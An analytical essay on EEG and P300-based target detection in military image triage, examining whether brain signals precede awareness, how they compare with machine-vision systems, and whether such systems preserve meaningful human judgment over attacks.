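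It is unclear whether people search unmarked ground less carefully when a system has marked other places. None of the Honeywell, Columbia and UCSD trials appears to have measured this. The camera searches that Ries and colleagues ran offer a little indirect evidence that people don't always stick to where a system points them. The researchers started the camera fairly close to the target, but some volunteers moved away to check doors, windows and cars. Starting closer to the target affected search times only when the camera started within 100 pixels of it. However, a starting view is a much weaker hint than a coloured hotspot, and the volunteers may not have known that it meant anything.

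Ries and colleagues concluded that operators with an accurate cue should learn to stay near it and "suppress their instinct" to follow the context. This training would save time when the cue was right, but would make operators less likely to look in the right place when it was wrong.

A better test would hide known targets in unmarked areas and compare how many of those targets people found with and without the marks. Makeig suggested adding known targets to the stream for a different reason, to give analysts feedback on their brain responses. The UCSD team also considered showing doubtful chips again in a later burst and averaging the scores. That could recover a target with a middling score, but not one that the viewer's brain had barely responded to.

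### How an alert can become a trigger

An alert leaves the decision to a person only if that person checks it. At the rate DARPA reported for CT2WS, a soldier on an eight-hour watch would get about 40 false alarms. If the soldier's unit is under attack and the soldier fires on one alert in ten without checking, about four false alarms will lead to gunfire, assuming a careful check always exposes a false alarm. If the soldier fires on half of the alerts without checking, about 20 will. For the unchecked alerts, the same equipment works much like a neural trigger. The soldier still has to pull the trigger and could refuse, but knows little about the target beyond the classifier's score. The same problem arises when people hurriedly approve targets chosen by an algorithm.

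A second look can also disappear when one person passes an alert to another. An operator's display might send flagged locations straight to a gun crew to save time. The crew may then assume that the operator has checked them, while the operator expects the crew to do it, so neither may see a reason to stop the attack even though either could.

In some designs, the amount of human checking is adjustable. When Marathe and colleagues simulated having a person label the low-confidence images, they varied the person's share from none to 90% of all images. A commander short of time could lower that share, and fewer of the people in the pictures would get a second look. The simulation can't show how well a rushed person would do, because the researchers assumed that people with unlimited time label every image correctly.

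The signal may get worse when people are busy. In an experiment reported by Ries and colleagues, ten people watched either one rapid stream or two at once, and the AUROC fell from 0.80 with one stream to 0.69 with two. In another experiment, people watched one stream while pressing a key whenever a green dot appeared on a map. The AUROC stayed at 0.84, but they responded to 87% of the dots, down from 91% when they had only the map to watch. The commanders in the simulator also had to look out for roadside bombs and answer the radio. In a real battle, such demands could weaken the brain signal when commanders have the least time to check it.

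Designers can limit the harm from an unanswered alert by choosing what happens when time runs out. If the alert lapses, a rushed soldier may miss a real target. If the attack goes ahead unless someone cancels it, the same delay could kill someone the soldier would have spared with a few more seconds to decide. Requiring an answer before any attack prevents silence from counting as approval, although the answer may still be careless.

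## Whether the brain signal comes before awareness

DARPA has said more than once that an operator's brain can detect a target before the operator is aware of it. According to *Mind Meld for Sat Sort*, Amy Kruse, who managed Neurotechnology for Intelligence Analysts in its early days, told a DARPA conference in August 2005 that an analyst's brain registers a discovery "long before" the analyst "becomes cognitively aware of it". In its 2012 announcement about CT2WS, *Linking human brainwaves, improved sensors and cognitive algorithms to improve target detection*, DARPA wrote that the brain detects movement or something unexpected and produces a P300 even though the person "may not be consciously aware" of it.

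If the brain signal comes before awareness, that is a serious problem for the view that the operator is exercising judgment, because people can't assess something they don't know they have seen. It would also be the best reason to use EEG, because an EEG cap might detect targets that operators don't notice and so can't report by pressing a button.

"Preconscious" can mean three different things in claims like these:

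- The brain responds before the operator presses a key.
- The brain responds before the operator becomes aware of the target.
- The brain responds and the operator never becomes aware of the target.

Kruse made a claim about awareness but then compared the brain signal with key presses, concluding that the brain can signal a discovery three times faster than the analyst can respond. If, for example, the brain response begins after 300 milliseconds and the analyst presses a key after 900, the brain response is three times faster than the key press. But the analyst could have become aware of the target at any point between the two, or even before the brain response that the computer detects.

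DARPA's 2012 wording is also ambiguous, since it could describe someone who is briefly unaware of a target or someone who never notices it. In the same announcement, DARPA says that the cap records when "the operator detects a threat", which sounds like something the operator would know about.

### From the picture to the key press

The timeline below combines results from several experiments with different pictures and tasks, so the times are only approximate.

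| Time after the picture appears | What happens |
|---|---|
| 100 milliseconds | At ten pictures a second, the next picture replaces it |
| 150–190 milliseconds | The EEG first carries a little information about whether the picture was a target |
| About 270 milliseconds | Brain responses to words that people see begin to differ from responses to words they miss |
| 250–400 milliseconds | The first large peak in useful information, partly from the front of the head |
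| 500–700 milliseconds | The second large peak, including the P3b |
| 800–1,000 milliseconds | The classifier has all the EEG it needs |

Few neuroscientists would dispute that the brain starts processing a picture before the viewer is aware of it. Makeig cites evidence that some dopamine neurons in monkeys change their firing about 50 milliseconds after a stimulus that signals an unexpected reward, and suggests that such systems may act before a person consciously perceives exactly what an object is. A targeting system can use this early activity only if the electrodes can detect it and it distinguishes targets from everything else.

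The brain signal seems to come only slightly before awareness. Makeig plots the timing for two of the UCSD analysts, and in both the EEG carried almost no information about targets in the first 100 milliseconds. A small peak came at about 150 milliseconds in one analyst and 190 in the other, and the large peaks came only after about 250. Makeig also points out that the early difference Thorpe and colleagues found emerged only from averages of hundreds of showings.

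The brain response begins before the key press. In earlier experiments with simple targets, Makeig's group found that people started their fastest key presses at about the time the P3f, a wave over the front of the head, peaked. The P3f is an early part of the late response that also includes the P3b.

The computer's result comes later, though, so a quick viewer could press a key first. The UCSD system, for example, produced its scores only after the burst ended.

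The signal is preconscious in the sense that it begins before the key press. This is very weak evidence that it begins before awareness, because people are normally aware of what they are reacting to before they finish reacting. For example, a driver who brakes for a child sees the child before their foot reaches the pedal.

### What the developers found

The people who built these systems were more cautious than DARPA. Sajda and colleagues write that they assumed viewers were conscious of every target the system detected, and that they had "no evidence" of unconscious or subliminal processing. But they don't report asking viewers what they had noticed in each picture, so their trials could not have provided much evidence either way.

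The UCSD team looked for unconscious detections, which Makeig describes as cases where several brain regions respond correctly to a target but the person fails to report it. In pilot data, the team could not identify such cases with high confidence from single showings, which helps explain why it zeroed the scores of any burst that the analyst reported as empty.

This is the most direct evidence from any of the developers, and it counts against the idea that an EEG cap can find what the analyst misses. It doesn't rule out unconscious detection, because the team trained its classifier only on bursts that the viewer had answered correctly. The classifier therefore learned what the EEG looks like when someone notices a target and reports it. If an unnoticed target produces a different pattern, the classifier could not have learned it.

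The analysts' answers were also an imperfect measure of awareness. Analysts answered once after each burst of about four seconds, not after each chip. An analyst who reported no target might have noticed a helipad near the start and forgotten it, or seen a doubtful shape and decided not to count it.

The recordings from the helipad trial could support a better test. The three analysts missed 38 helipads between them, apparently all in bursts that they had reported as empty. Researchers could use the EEG to score the chips in those bursts and check whether the missed helipads ranked above the empty chips around them. If the analysts' brains had not registered the helipads, the AUROC should be about 0.5. With 38 independent targets, it would exceed 0.59 by chance only about one time in 40, so the test would probably detect even a modest effect. Makeig reports no such analysis. A high AUROC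 would not show whether the analysts had been unaware of the helipads or had noticed them and forgotten.

### Subliminal, preconscious and conscious

Neuroscientists have a narrower meaning for "preconscious". Dehaene, Changeux and colleagues (2006), in *Conscious, preconscious, and subliminal processing*, use it for one of three states that a picture can be in once it has reached the brain:

| State | Strength of the signal from the eyes | Attention | Can the person report the picture? |
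|---|---|---|---|
| Subliminal | Too weak or interrupted too soon | On the picture or elsewhere | No |
| Preconscious | Strong enough | Elsewhere | Not yet, but they could if their attention shifted in time |
| Conscious | Strong enough | On the picture | Yes |

The division comes from global neuronal workspace theory. According to this theory, the visual areas at the back of the brain can do a lot of processing on a picture without the person being aware of it. The person becomes aware when the activity spreads to a network of neurons with long connections, mainly in the parietal and frontal regions. That network sends signals back to the visual areas and strengthens their activity, which in turn strengthens activity in the network. The information can then outlast the picture, and the person can talk about it, use it to plan, or remember it.

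Because the process reinforces itself, it has a threshold. Activity just above the threshold grows until it spreads through the whole network, which Dehaene and colleagues call ignition, while activity just below it dies away. In their simulations, the threshold shifts with how alert the brain is and what it was doing just before the picture appeared. The same image chip could therefore trigger ignition on one showing and not on the next.

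A preconscious picture produces a signal strong enough to enter the network but has not entered it, usually because the network is busy with something else. The visual areas can hold the picture for a few hundred milliseconds. If the network becomes free in that time, the person sees the picture a little late. If another picture overwrites it first, the person never sees it. So "preconscious" in this technical sense covers both targets the operator is about to notice and targets they will never notice.

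In this theory, the P300 is a sign that the viewer has become conscious of a picture. Dehaene and colleagues list it among the late brain responses that accompany conscious perception. Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene (2007), in *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*, flashed a target, followed it with a mask, varied the gap between them and asked people how visible the target was. When people saw the target, activity spread across the frontal, parietal and temporal regions from about 300 milliseconds. The researchers concluded that this late stage "can be regarded as a marker of consciousness". If they are right, and the P3b belongs to that stage, a P3b could hardly be preconscious.

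The same experiment gives a rough idea of why operators miss targets. Del Cul and colleagues put the threshold for seeing the target at a gap of about 50 milliseconds between target and mask. At ten pictures a second, each picture has about 100 milliseconds before the next one masks it. A faint helipad probably needs more time than a simple laboratory target, but this suggests that many targets in a rapid stream are strong enough to see. When an operator misses one of these, a likely reason is that they were attending to something else.

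### The attentional blink

In a 2005 experiment, Claire Sergent, Sylvain Baillet and Stanislas Dehaene studied what happens in the brain during the attentional blink, when people often fail to notice a target that comes soon after another one. In his slides for a March 2026 lecture at the Collège de France, Dehaene shows how the experiment was designed and uses it to argue that conscious perception is all-or-nothing (Dehaene, 2026).

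People watched a stream of letter strings that contained two targets. The first was a string such as OXXO, and the second, three or eight screens later, was a number word such as "cinq" (French for five). Afterwards they answered a question about the first target and rated how much of the second they had seen, from nothing to all of it. Most ratings fell near one end of the scale or the other.

The same word was sometimes visible and sometimes not, so the researchers could compare brain responses to identical stimuli. For about 180 milliseconds, the responses over the visual areas were large and almost the same whether or not people saw the word. The responses began to differ at around 270 milliseconds, and several later ones appeared only when people had seen the word. When people missed the word, their ratings were no higher than when there was no word.

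This result counts against the idea that EEG can detect targets the operator has missed. The missed words reached the visual areas but did not evoke the late responses that carry most of the useful information for EEG targeting systems. A system that relies on those responses will tend to miss the same targets as the operator.

A system could in principle use the earlier activity, which still occurred when people missed the word. But every picture in a stream evokes an early visual response, and the system would have to pick out the small part of that response that depends on whether the picture is a target. The faint early peaks in the two UCSD analysts suggest that this would be very difficult from a single showing.

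The blink also affects targets that people eventually notice. Dehaene's slides cite an experiment by Vul, Nieuwenstein and Kanwisher, which found that the blink suppresses selection of the second target, delays it and spreads it over time. In a stream of satellite images, an analyst could therefore notice a second helipad but link it to the wrong chip. If the brain response also came late, the classifier could make the same mistake.

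Designers can't easily work around the blink by discounting a fixed number of chips after each target. In a pilot experiment for the UCSD project, people looked for watches and faces among equally complex pictures. The length of the blink depended on the kind of object, so the team concluded that it had limited ability to predict which chips an analyst would miss.

### Awareness before the P3b

Other researchers think that people become aware of a picture earlier, and that the P3b reflects what they then do with it. Pitts and colleagues explain in *Isolating neural correlates of conscious perception* (2014) that most experiments ask people to report what they see, so brain activity involved in reporting is easily mistaken for activity involved in seeing. In their words, people who have to report something are "doing something extra" with information they are already conscious of.

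*Neural Correlates of Conscious Motion Perception* (2018) summarises work in which Pitts and colleagues showed people two kinds of stimulus and had them respond to only one. The other kind was easy to see but irrelevant to the task. The stimuli people were looking for evoked a strong P3b, while the irrelevant ones evoked none, although people said afterwards that they had seen them. An earlier wave, called the visual awareness negativity, distinguished seen from unseen stimuli whether or not they were relevant to the task.

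The 2018 study also describes a weakness in this evidence, and Pitts and colleagues acknowledged it. Their questionnaire about the irrelevant stimuli came after a block of 600 trials. On average, people were recalling something unimportant from more than five minutes earlier, so their answers couldn't show whether they had been aware of it on any particular trial.

When Michael Cohen, Pitts and colleagues removed the need to report in a 2020 experiment, the P3b disappeared even for stimuli that should have been visible. Chen, Cheng and Hsieh (2022), in *P3b Does Not Reflect Perceived Contrasts*, tested whether this could be because people pay less attention, and so see less, when they have nothing to report. People did see the stimuli less clearly when they didn't have to report them, but this loss of clarity made no difference to the size of the P3b, so it probably doesn't explain why the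 P3b disappeared.

The disagreement is hard to settle because each side has a reason to distrust the other's method. Dehaene and colleagues insist on asking people what they saw, preferably on every trial, because people can miss something in plain view. In experiments they cite, people failed to see an unattended object that stayed at the centre of their gaze for 700 milliseconds. Pitts and colleagues object that asking on every trial adds brain activity that the experiment needs to exclude.

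A large experiment published in 2025 did not resolve this. The Cogitate Consortium brought together supporters of global workspace theory and a rival, integrated information theory, which places consciousness mainly towards the back of the brain. Both sides agreed on predictions in advance, and some of each theory's predictions failed. For example, global workspace theory predicted a second burst of frontal activity when a picture disappeared, but the researchers mostly didn't find it. The pictures were clearly visible and stayed on screen for at least half a second, so the experiment did not compare seen and unseen targets or test whether the P3b marks the difference.

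Neither theory supports Kruse's claim that the signal comes "long before" the analyst knows. The P3b arises as the person becomes aware of the target if the workspace theory is right, or afterwards if Pitts and colleagues are. Nobody can time awareness to the millisecond, so the first part of the P300 might begin slightly before awareness does.

The dispute matters more for things an operator sees without producing a signal. If the P3b depends on relevance to the task, an operator looking for missile launchers could clearly see an ambulance without producing a P3b. A low EEG score would then not mean that the operator had missed the ambulance.

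### P300s to things that people did not see

Some experiments do report a P300 to things that people never became aware of. To assess them, it helps to know what researchers mean by "unseen". *Conscious and Nonconscious Processes* describes two standards. One is to ask people whether they saw the stimulus. The other comes from signal-detection theory and requires that people can't tell when the stimulus is there. Researchers measure this ability as

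d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. If someone says "yes" to 30% of targets and also to 30% of blank screens, d′ is zero and the answers are worthless. If they say "yes" to 30% of targets but only 5% of blanks, d′ is about 1.1. That person denies seeing most of the targets, but may just be reluctant to say "yes" without being sure.

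If an EEG cap flags a helipad that the analyst didn't report, the analyst may have had a faint impression of it but set a high standard for reporting. The cap would still be useful, but the result would not be evidence of unconscious detection.

One experiment met the stricter standard. The researchers showed the words LEFT and RIGHT for one millisecond, which made d′ zero. One word appeared 80% of the time and the other 20%. The rare word evoked a larger positive wave than the common one between 200 and 900 milliseconds, and also in a narrower window from 400 to 760. Silverstein and colleagues reported in 2015 that undetectable oddballs can evoke a P3b specifically. These results are evidence against the claim that a P3b always means awareness.

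The results with briefly shown words are much weaker support for DARPA's claim. The wave appeared in averages over many showings, but a targeting system has only one showing to work with. The words were invisible because they were shown so briefly, whereas an operator who misses a target in a stream has often had enough time to see it but was attending to something else. The attentional-blink experiment is closer to that situation, and the late responses were missing there.

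Two papers from late 2026 disagree about how much unseen things affect people, though neither measured the P300. In *Is it possible to make unconscious inferences?* (October 2026), people made decisions based on stimuli hidden between two masks. They were right 58% of the time when the decision was simple and 54% when they had to combine the hidden stimulus with a visible one. When they also had to draw a logical inference, they did not reliably beat chance.

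If guessing would give 50%, these are small effects. Suppose people used the hidden stimulus on a share k of the trials and guessed on the rest. Then

0.58 = k + 0.5(1 − k)

which makes k 0.16. The hidden stimulus would have determined about one simple decision in six, and by the same calculation about one in twelve of the intermediate ones.

The calculation also shows how fragile such results are, because people who glimpsed the stimulus on 16% of the trials and guessed on the others would have scored exactly the same without any unconscious influence. *Remaking “The Unconscious” Paradigm, Act I* (November 2026) reports a similar pattern. When researchers suppressed images from view, people's bodily and behavioural responses occurred only on the trials where they had become aware of the image.

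Even if unconscious detection is real, it would still depend partly on the operator's intentions. Dehaene and colleagues review experiments in which the instructions people were given changed how their brains processed words and shapes they couldn't see. One patient, GY, had lost sight in part of his visual field and denied seeing anything there, but he responded faster and more accurately to a target in that area when a visible arrow pointed to it. Similarly, an operator might respond to an unseen launcher because they were told to look for launchers.

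People can apply a rule they have consciously adopted to something they don't see, but the unseen thing doesn't seem to lead them to change the rule. In one experiment that Dehaene and colleagues describe, people became more careful after a trial with conflicting information if they had seen the conflict, but not if it was subliminal. An unconscious response to a target might therefore reflect the operator's orders, but it would not give the operator a reason to question them.

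A P300 can probably occur without awareness under some laboratory conditions. Neither the image-triage teams nor DARPA has published evidence that an EEG cap can use such a response to a single showing of an image to find a target the operator never noticed, and the UCSD team tried to do this and gave up.

The philosopher Ned Block argues that people can be conscious of more than they can report. When researchers flash a grid of letters, viewers say they saw all of it, although they can name only the row they are asked about. If he is right, an analyst who reports no target might still have briefly experienced one, though experiments may never be able to test this. Dehaene and colleagues think viewers are mistaken about how much they see, since people also fail to notice large changes in a scene they claim to see in full. Either way, analysts can't use an experience they can't report to correct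 the computer.

### Aware of the target but unable to reconsider

Even if operators are usually aware of the targets that EEG detects, that awareness can come too late to help them judge the targets. At ten pictures a second, an operator who becomes aware of a target after about 300 milliseconds is already looking at the third picture after it. By the second large peak in the EEG, at around 550 milliseconds, they are looking at the fifth. They can't look at the target again to check it, and each new picture makes it harder to remember.

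Stopping to think about one picture also makes it harder to deal with the next ones. When people do two tasks in quick succession, perception and movement continue at their usual speed, but the decision about the second task has to wait until the first is finished (Marti et al., 2011, *A shared cortical bottleneck underlying Attentional Blink and Psychological Refractory Period*). In a rapid stream, a picture that has to wait may be overwritten before the operator gets to it.

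Suppose one picture in 50 looks doubtful and the operator spends a second thinking about each one. At ten pictures a second, a doubtful picture comes up every five seconds, so the operator would be distracted for a fifth of the session. Operators who want to find as many targets as possible therefore have good reason to wait until the burst is over before reconsidering any picture.

To hold back a response, an operator would also need time between becoming aware of the target and producing the signal. According to the workspace theory, there is no such gap, because the signal is part of becoming aware. According to Pitts and colleagues, there might be a gap of a few tenths of a second, but the operator can't stop a P3b halfway, as they could a movement.

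Awareness does affect what can happen next, because people can remember and report what they were aware of. An operator who has second thoughts can mention them at the end of the burst and ask to see the picture again. If the brain signal triggered a weapon, the operator could do this only after the weapon had fired.

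## Whether machine vision has made the brain signal unnecessary

DARPA's contractors showed people rapid image streams because computers could not find the targets on their own. In 2010, Sajda and colleagues thought that general-purpose machine vision was still "many years, if not decades, away", and proposed combining the software of the time with a human viewer's ability to recognize almost anything at a glance. Software now finds many kinds of object in satellite and drone pictures without using a viewer's brain signals, and it usually outperforms EEG-based detection on the same pictures.

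### From hand-written descriptions to Maven

Columbia's partners at Siemens had to describe an airfield to their software as a set of strips and buildings. A deep neural network instead learns what to look for from labelled examples. In 2012, the year DARPA announced the CT2WS results, a network of this kind won ImageNet, the best-known contest in image recognition. Its top five guesses missed the right label for 15% of pictures, compared with 26% for the runner-up.

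The Defense Department started Project Maven in 2017 to apply such networks to drone video, which it was collecting much faster than analysts could watch. The Maven Smart System now combines the networks' detections with other intelligence. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that this system has replaced "six, eight, ten" others that the military used for analysing data.

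NGA, which was to have received the EEG prototypes, is also investing in machine vision. Its priorities in 2025 included more money for AI computing and more trust in AI among its staff (Albon, 2025, *Geospatial-intelligence agency aims for more AI resources in 2025*). In July 2026 it asked companies for AI that can detect changes on the ground anywhere in the world (Vance, 2026, *NGA Launches CSO Seeking AI-Powered Global Foundation GEOINT Change Detection Solutions*). The US Navy has hired the satellite company Vantor to "fingerprint" dark fleets, groups of ships that hide their identity or movements (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. Navy, Quad partners move to ‘fingerprint’ dark fleets in the Pacific*).

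These purchases show what the agencies prefer, but not how accurate the software is. Bloomberg reported in early 2024 that soldiers in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, while Maven was right about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Machine vision has improved quickly since then, so those figures probably understate what Maven can do now. The drop in snow still shows how much a change in conditions can matter. A network trained mostly on images of tanks in deserts may do badly on images of tanks in snow.

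Unfamiliar behaviour can also defeat a detector. In *Four Battlegrounds*, Paul Scharre describes a test in which eight US Marines tried to reach a camera whose software had learned to recognize people from footage of Marines walking. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. The software detected none of them. A person watching would have noticed a moving box at once, and the sight would probably have produced a P300. But that software was trained on a few days of footage, and a newer model that can describe a whole scene might well flag a moving box as unusual. Decoys are a different problem, because a good inflatable tank looks like a tank to people as well.

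### Brains and networks on the same pictures

The fairest test gives the same pictures to a person wearing an EEG cap and to a vision model. Few experiments do this, and most of the recent ones come from China.

The largest study is *Integrating Language-Image Prior into EEG Decoding for Cross-Task Zero-Calibration RSVP-BCI*, by Li, Wei and colleagues (2025). They wanted to remove the calibration session, the practice each new user needs before a search. They recorded 71 people watching ten pictures a second, about 4% of which showed a target. Twenty people looked for aeroplanes in satellite pictures, 20 for cars in drone pictures, and 31 for people in street scenes. They trained a classifier on one of these tasks and tested it on another, with different viewers.

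They also tried a vision model on its own. It was based on CLIP, a network OpenAI released in 2021 that was trained on pictures and their captions and can compare a new picture with a phrase. They gave the model only the name of the target, such as "plane", and trained its final layers on a different kind of target.

This table averages the results over the two possible training tasks. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on targets and non-targets, so guessing would give 50%.

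| Target | EEG, Columbia's method | EEG, newer method | Vision model alone | Vision model and EEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplanes | 80.3% | 83.4% | 86.8% | 89.2% |
| Cars | 78.0% | 81.7% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| People | 74.3% | 76.2% | 81.8% | 83.4% |

The newer EEG method beat Columbia's by only two to four percentage points, although Columbia's dates from 2006. The vision model did better than EEG on aeroplanes and people, and slightly worse on cars. Combining the vision model with EEG gave the best result each time.

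The comparison puts both methods at a disadvantage, machine vision more than EEG. Calibrating the EEG classifier for each viewer would probably have raised its scores. But the satellite pictures came from DIOR, a public collection labelled for training object detectors, so anyone looking for aeroplanes could have trained a network to find them. CLIP was also four years old by then, and it processed each picture shrunk to 224 pixels a side.

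Adding EEG doesn't always help. When Li and colleagues used a simpler way of combining it with the vision model, the score for people fell to 81.1%, slightly below the vision model alone. Even their best result would leave many false alarms to check. If the combined system gets 89% of both targets and non-targets right, and 4% of pictures show an aeroplane, about three-quarters of the pictures it flags will have no aeroplane in them.

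Vision models also do well on pictures of faces. In *EEGFaceSem*, 30 volunteers viewed two pictures a second and looked for features such as a smile or blond hair. The best EEG classifier reached an average AUROC of 0.77 on volunteers it had not been trained on. CLIP separated the same groups of faces with AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.997. But the researchers had chosen faces that showed each feature clearly, which made the task easier than searching a battlefield.

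EEG should be most useful when the pictures are poor. *Low-Quality Video Target Detection Based on EEG Signal Using Eye Movement Alignment* lists camouflage, blur, low resolution and partly hidden objects among the difficulties for machine vision in drone video. He, Zhu and colleagues, in *Dual Brain EEG Decoding for Target Detection via Joint Learning*, give a similar reason for combining EEG from two viewers. But such pictures may be just as hard for people to interpret.

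In *Uncertainty Aware Human-machine Collaboration in Camouflaged Object Detection*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared a vision model with EEG from eight people looking for camouflaged objects. The model was right 89.9% of the time and EEG 76.8%. Using EEG only for the fifth of the pictures on which the model was least certain raised overall accuracy to 92.6%. If these figures are simple shares of all the pictures, EEG was about 13 percentage points more accurate than the model on that fifth.

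However, the viewers saw only one picture a second, which is slow enough for a person to easily press a button for the right one. The improvement may therefore have come from involving a person rather than from reading the brain signal.

None of these experiments appears to compare EEG with both a button press and a vision model. In *Dynamic probability integration for electroencephalography-based rapid serial visual presentation performance enhancement* (Cui, Xie and colleagues, 2022), nine people looked for vehicles in night-time pictures shown at five a second and pressed the space bar when they saw one. The researchers reported how well EEG and a vision model did, but not how well the key presses did. The earlier CT2WS results are so hard to interpret because they also lack a comparison with a button press.

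### What a second detector adds

A less accurate detector can still be valuable if it makes different mistakes. Suppose software misses 10 targets in 100 and an EEG system misses 20. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 2 targets in 100. But if the EEG system misses every target that the software misses, adding it still leaves 10 undetected.

This simple version leaves out false alarms, which pile up if an analyst has to check everything that either detector flags. The measure d′, which researchers use to test whether people can see a hidden word, takes both kinds of error into account. A higher d′ means that a detector separates targets from non-targets better. If a is the d′ of the software and b that of the EEG, and their errors are unrelated, the best combination of the two has

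d′² = a² + b²

In the night-time experiment, Cui and colleagues trained YOLOv3, a detector from 2018, on 2,000 pictures. Its AUROC was 0.867, and that of EEG was 0.818. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, these correspond to d′ values of 1.57 and 1.28. For independent errors, the formula gives a combined d′ of 2.03, or an AUROC of about 0.92. The combined system reached 0.912, so the errors may have been close to independent. The benefit varied among the nine participants, and for two of them the combination had a lower AUROC than the software alone.

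Suppose a better detector has an AUROC of 0.98, or a d′ of 2.90. Adding the same EEG would raise the AUROC to only about 0.988, even if the detector's errors were still unrelated to the EEG's.

If the errors are related, the formula becomes

d′² = (a² + b² − 2ρab) / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the two detectors' scores among pictures of the same kind (targets or non-targets). The gain disappears completely when ρ reaches b/a. With the 2018 detector, that would take a correlation of 0.82. With the better one, 0.44 would be enough. The better the software gets, the less its errors need to overlap with the viewer's before the EEG becomes useless.

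There is some evidence that people and detection software miss some of the same things. Camouflage that hides a soldier from people tends to hide them from the software too. Yang and colleagues found that the camouflaged objects their model missed were also hard for people to detect, but the empty pictures it wrongly flagged were not hard for people to judge. In *EEGFaceSem*, age was the hardest feature to detect, both for CLIP and from EEG. These results suggest that EEG is more useful for dismissing the software's false alarms, as CT2WS used it, than for finding targets the software missed.

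Having errors that are independent of a vision model's can also be a misleading sign of quality. Many EEG errors come from noise in the recording rather than from the viewer missing something. A vision model doesn't share those errors, but it wouldn't share the errors of random guessing either. Designers who want a second source of evidence could instead add a thermal camera, a differently trained network or, as in CT2WS, a radar, none of which gets tired.

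### Telling one kind of target from another

Researchers have also tried to use the brain response to tell which kind of target a person saw, as well as whether they saw one. Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring EEG and Eye Movement Fusion for Multi-Class Target RSVP-BCI*, had 43 people watch satellite pictures at ten a second and look for two similar kinds of target at once. The targets were civil and non-civil aircraft in one task, and harbours and car parks in another. About 6% of the pictures contained a target. The researchers recorded EEG, pupil size and gaze direction, and trained a network to classify each response as the first kind of target, the second kind or neither.

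Earlier work had found that two kinds of target evoke P300s that differ in size but occur at about the same time. The researchers acknowledge that the responses are very similar and that earlier methods were not good enough for practical use. They added eye tracking to help tell the two responses apart.

Relying on P300 size to tell a military aircraft from an airliner is risky in a weapon, because rarity and visibility also affect that size. If military aircraft were rarer than airliners in the training pictures but more common in a real search, the difference in P300 size might shrink or reverse. A vision model can learn to use the aircraft's shape, which doesn't change with how often the aircraft appears. The model can make mistakes too, but an analyst can check its answer against the same picture.

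### Targets that nobody has described

The case for EEG is stronger when nobody can say in advance what to look for, which is why Sajda and colleagues built a system with the EEG step first. Models like CLIP have weakened this case. In 2010, searching for a new kind of object without EEG meant writing a description in code or collecting examples. Now a user can often type a phrase. EEG might still help with things the user can't put into words or didn't think to ask for, such as a moving cardboard box.

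The brain response depends heavily on what the viewer has been told to find, though, so it can't be relied on to flag other threats. Startling pictures can trigger it even when the viewer wasn't told to look for them, but most startling things are not threats.

Some newer research looks for information that only the user has. In *Self-Calibrating BCIs* (2025), people viewed two faces per second while thinking of a target. The software combined their EEG with a vision network's numerical description of each face and learned, without labelled examples, to rank the faces by how well they matched the target. A better camera or vision model could not do this alone, because the pictures don't reveal which face the person has in mind.

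*Augmenting Human Performance with an XR Agent Learning from Online Behavior* (2026) describes a headset system that measures the brain's response each time the wearer's eyes settle on an object, so it doesn't need a rapid stream of images. To train it, wearers count the targets on a screen full of objects, without having to respond to each one. A system like this could learn during ordinary work what its wearer cares about.

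These are good uses for EEG, but they don't carry over well to targeting. A shopper or a photo editor is the authority on what they want, so a system that predicts their interest is working as intended. A soldier's interest doesn't make something a target. The commander's orders and the rules for using force are supposed to determine that, and people can write those down, tell them to the soldier and argue about them. If a soldier can't say why an object stands out, it makes sense to look again before acting.

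### Brain responses as training data

EEG can also help build a vision system that later works without it. The Israeli company InnerEye has marketed EEG headsets for screening baggage X-rays and for labelling pictures to train AI. The technique suits baggage screening because prohibited items are rare and a guard can open a suspicious bag. It also suits labelling, because a wrong label does no immediate harm and several people can look at the same picture.

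The Army Research Laboratory has tried something similar with threats, in an experiment described by AFCEA. Soldiers wearing EEG caps travelled through a simulated city, looking for possible threats such as a man with a weapon or an overturned table that could hide a bomb. They also looked for harmless versions, such as unarmed people and tables they could see under. A vision system examined the same scenes, and the researchers wanted to find out whether the soldiers' brain responses could help it pick out what people would notice. The article gives no accuracy figures.

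The soldiers were told to look for the harmless objects too, so those objects were relevant to their task and could have evoked P300s. The laboratory had already found that its EEG classifier often mistook unarmed people for armed ones. A vision system trained on such responses could learn to treat both as threats. Showing each scene to many soldiers would average out the noise in the recordings, but it would not correct a mistake most of their brains make. Marking the threats by hand would take longer, but the soldiers could think about each label first.

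A network can also learn to imitate the brain response. Wang (2019), in *Cortically coupled image computing*, trained a network on P300 signals to estimate how people's brains would respond to computer-generated pictures. Once trained, the network needed only the picture. Including the brain signals in training made its estimates more accurate.

A targeting network trained on soldiers' brain responses would remove the operator completely. It would flag whatever their brains had once responded to, with nobody looking. Like Goldberg's models of clinicians, it might use soldiers' expertise without any soldier judging the scene. Anyone who considers the brain response a human judgment has to explain what is lost when a network predicts that response correctly. If the loss is that the person might have noticed something new or changed their mind, then the chance to reconsider is what matters,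 and a system triggered directly by the brain response doesn't provide that chance either.

### Keeping the response for legal cover

An army might keep the EEG cap even after it stops improving accuracy. If a weapon's software found targets better than its operator did, but the rules required human involvement in every attack, the designers could make the weapon wait for the operator's P300 before firing. The records would then show a human response before each shot.

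Requiring a brain signal as well could make a practical difference. In the night-time experiment, the software wrongly flagged 13.1% of the pictures without a vehicle, and the EEG classifier 20.4%. If their errors were independent, requiring both to agree would cut the false-alarm rate to 2.7%, but it would also cut the share of vehicles detected from 66.5% to 48%. An army that mainly wanted to avoid wrongful attacks might accept missing more vehicles.

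But an army that kept the signal only to make it look as though a human was in control would have little reason to accept so many missed targets. It could lower the EEG cutoff until nearly everything passed. If 99 out of 100 of the software's choices passed, the operator's brain would still be recorded as having "confirmed" each attack, while having almost no effect on what the weapon did. To judge whether the requirement was a meaningful check, an inspector would need to know how often it stopped an attack and whether those attacks should have been stopped.

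There are good reasons to keep a person in the loop even if software is more accurate. Even if a program could predict a judge's rulings almost perfectly, people might still want the judge to decide, because a judge can hear a new argument and has to explain the ruling. Likewise, an officer who notices children beside a missile launcher can call off the attack, even if they were slow to spot the launcher.

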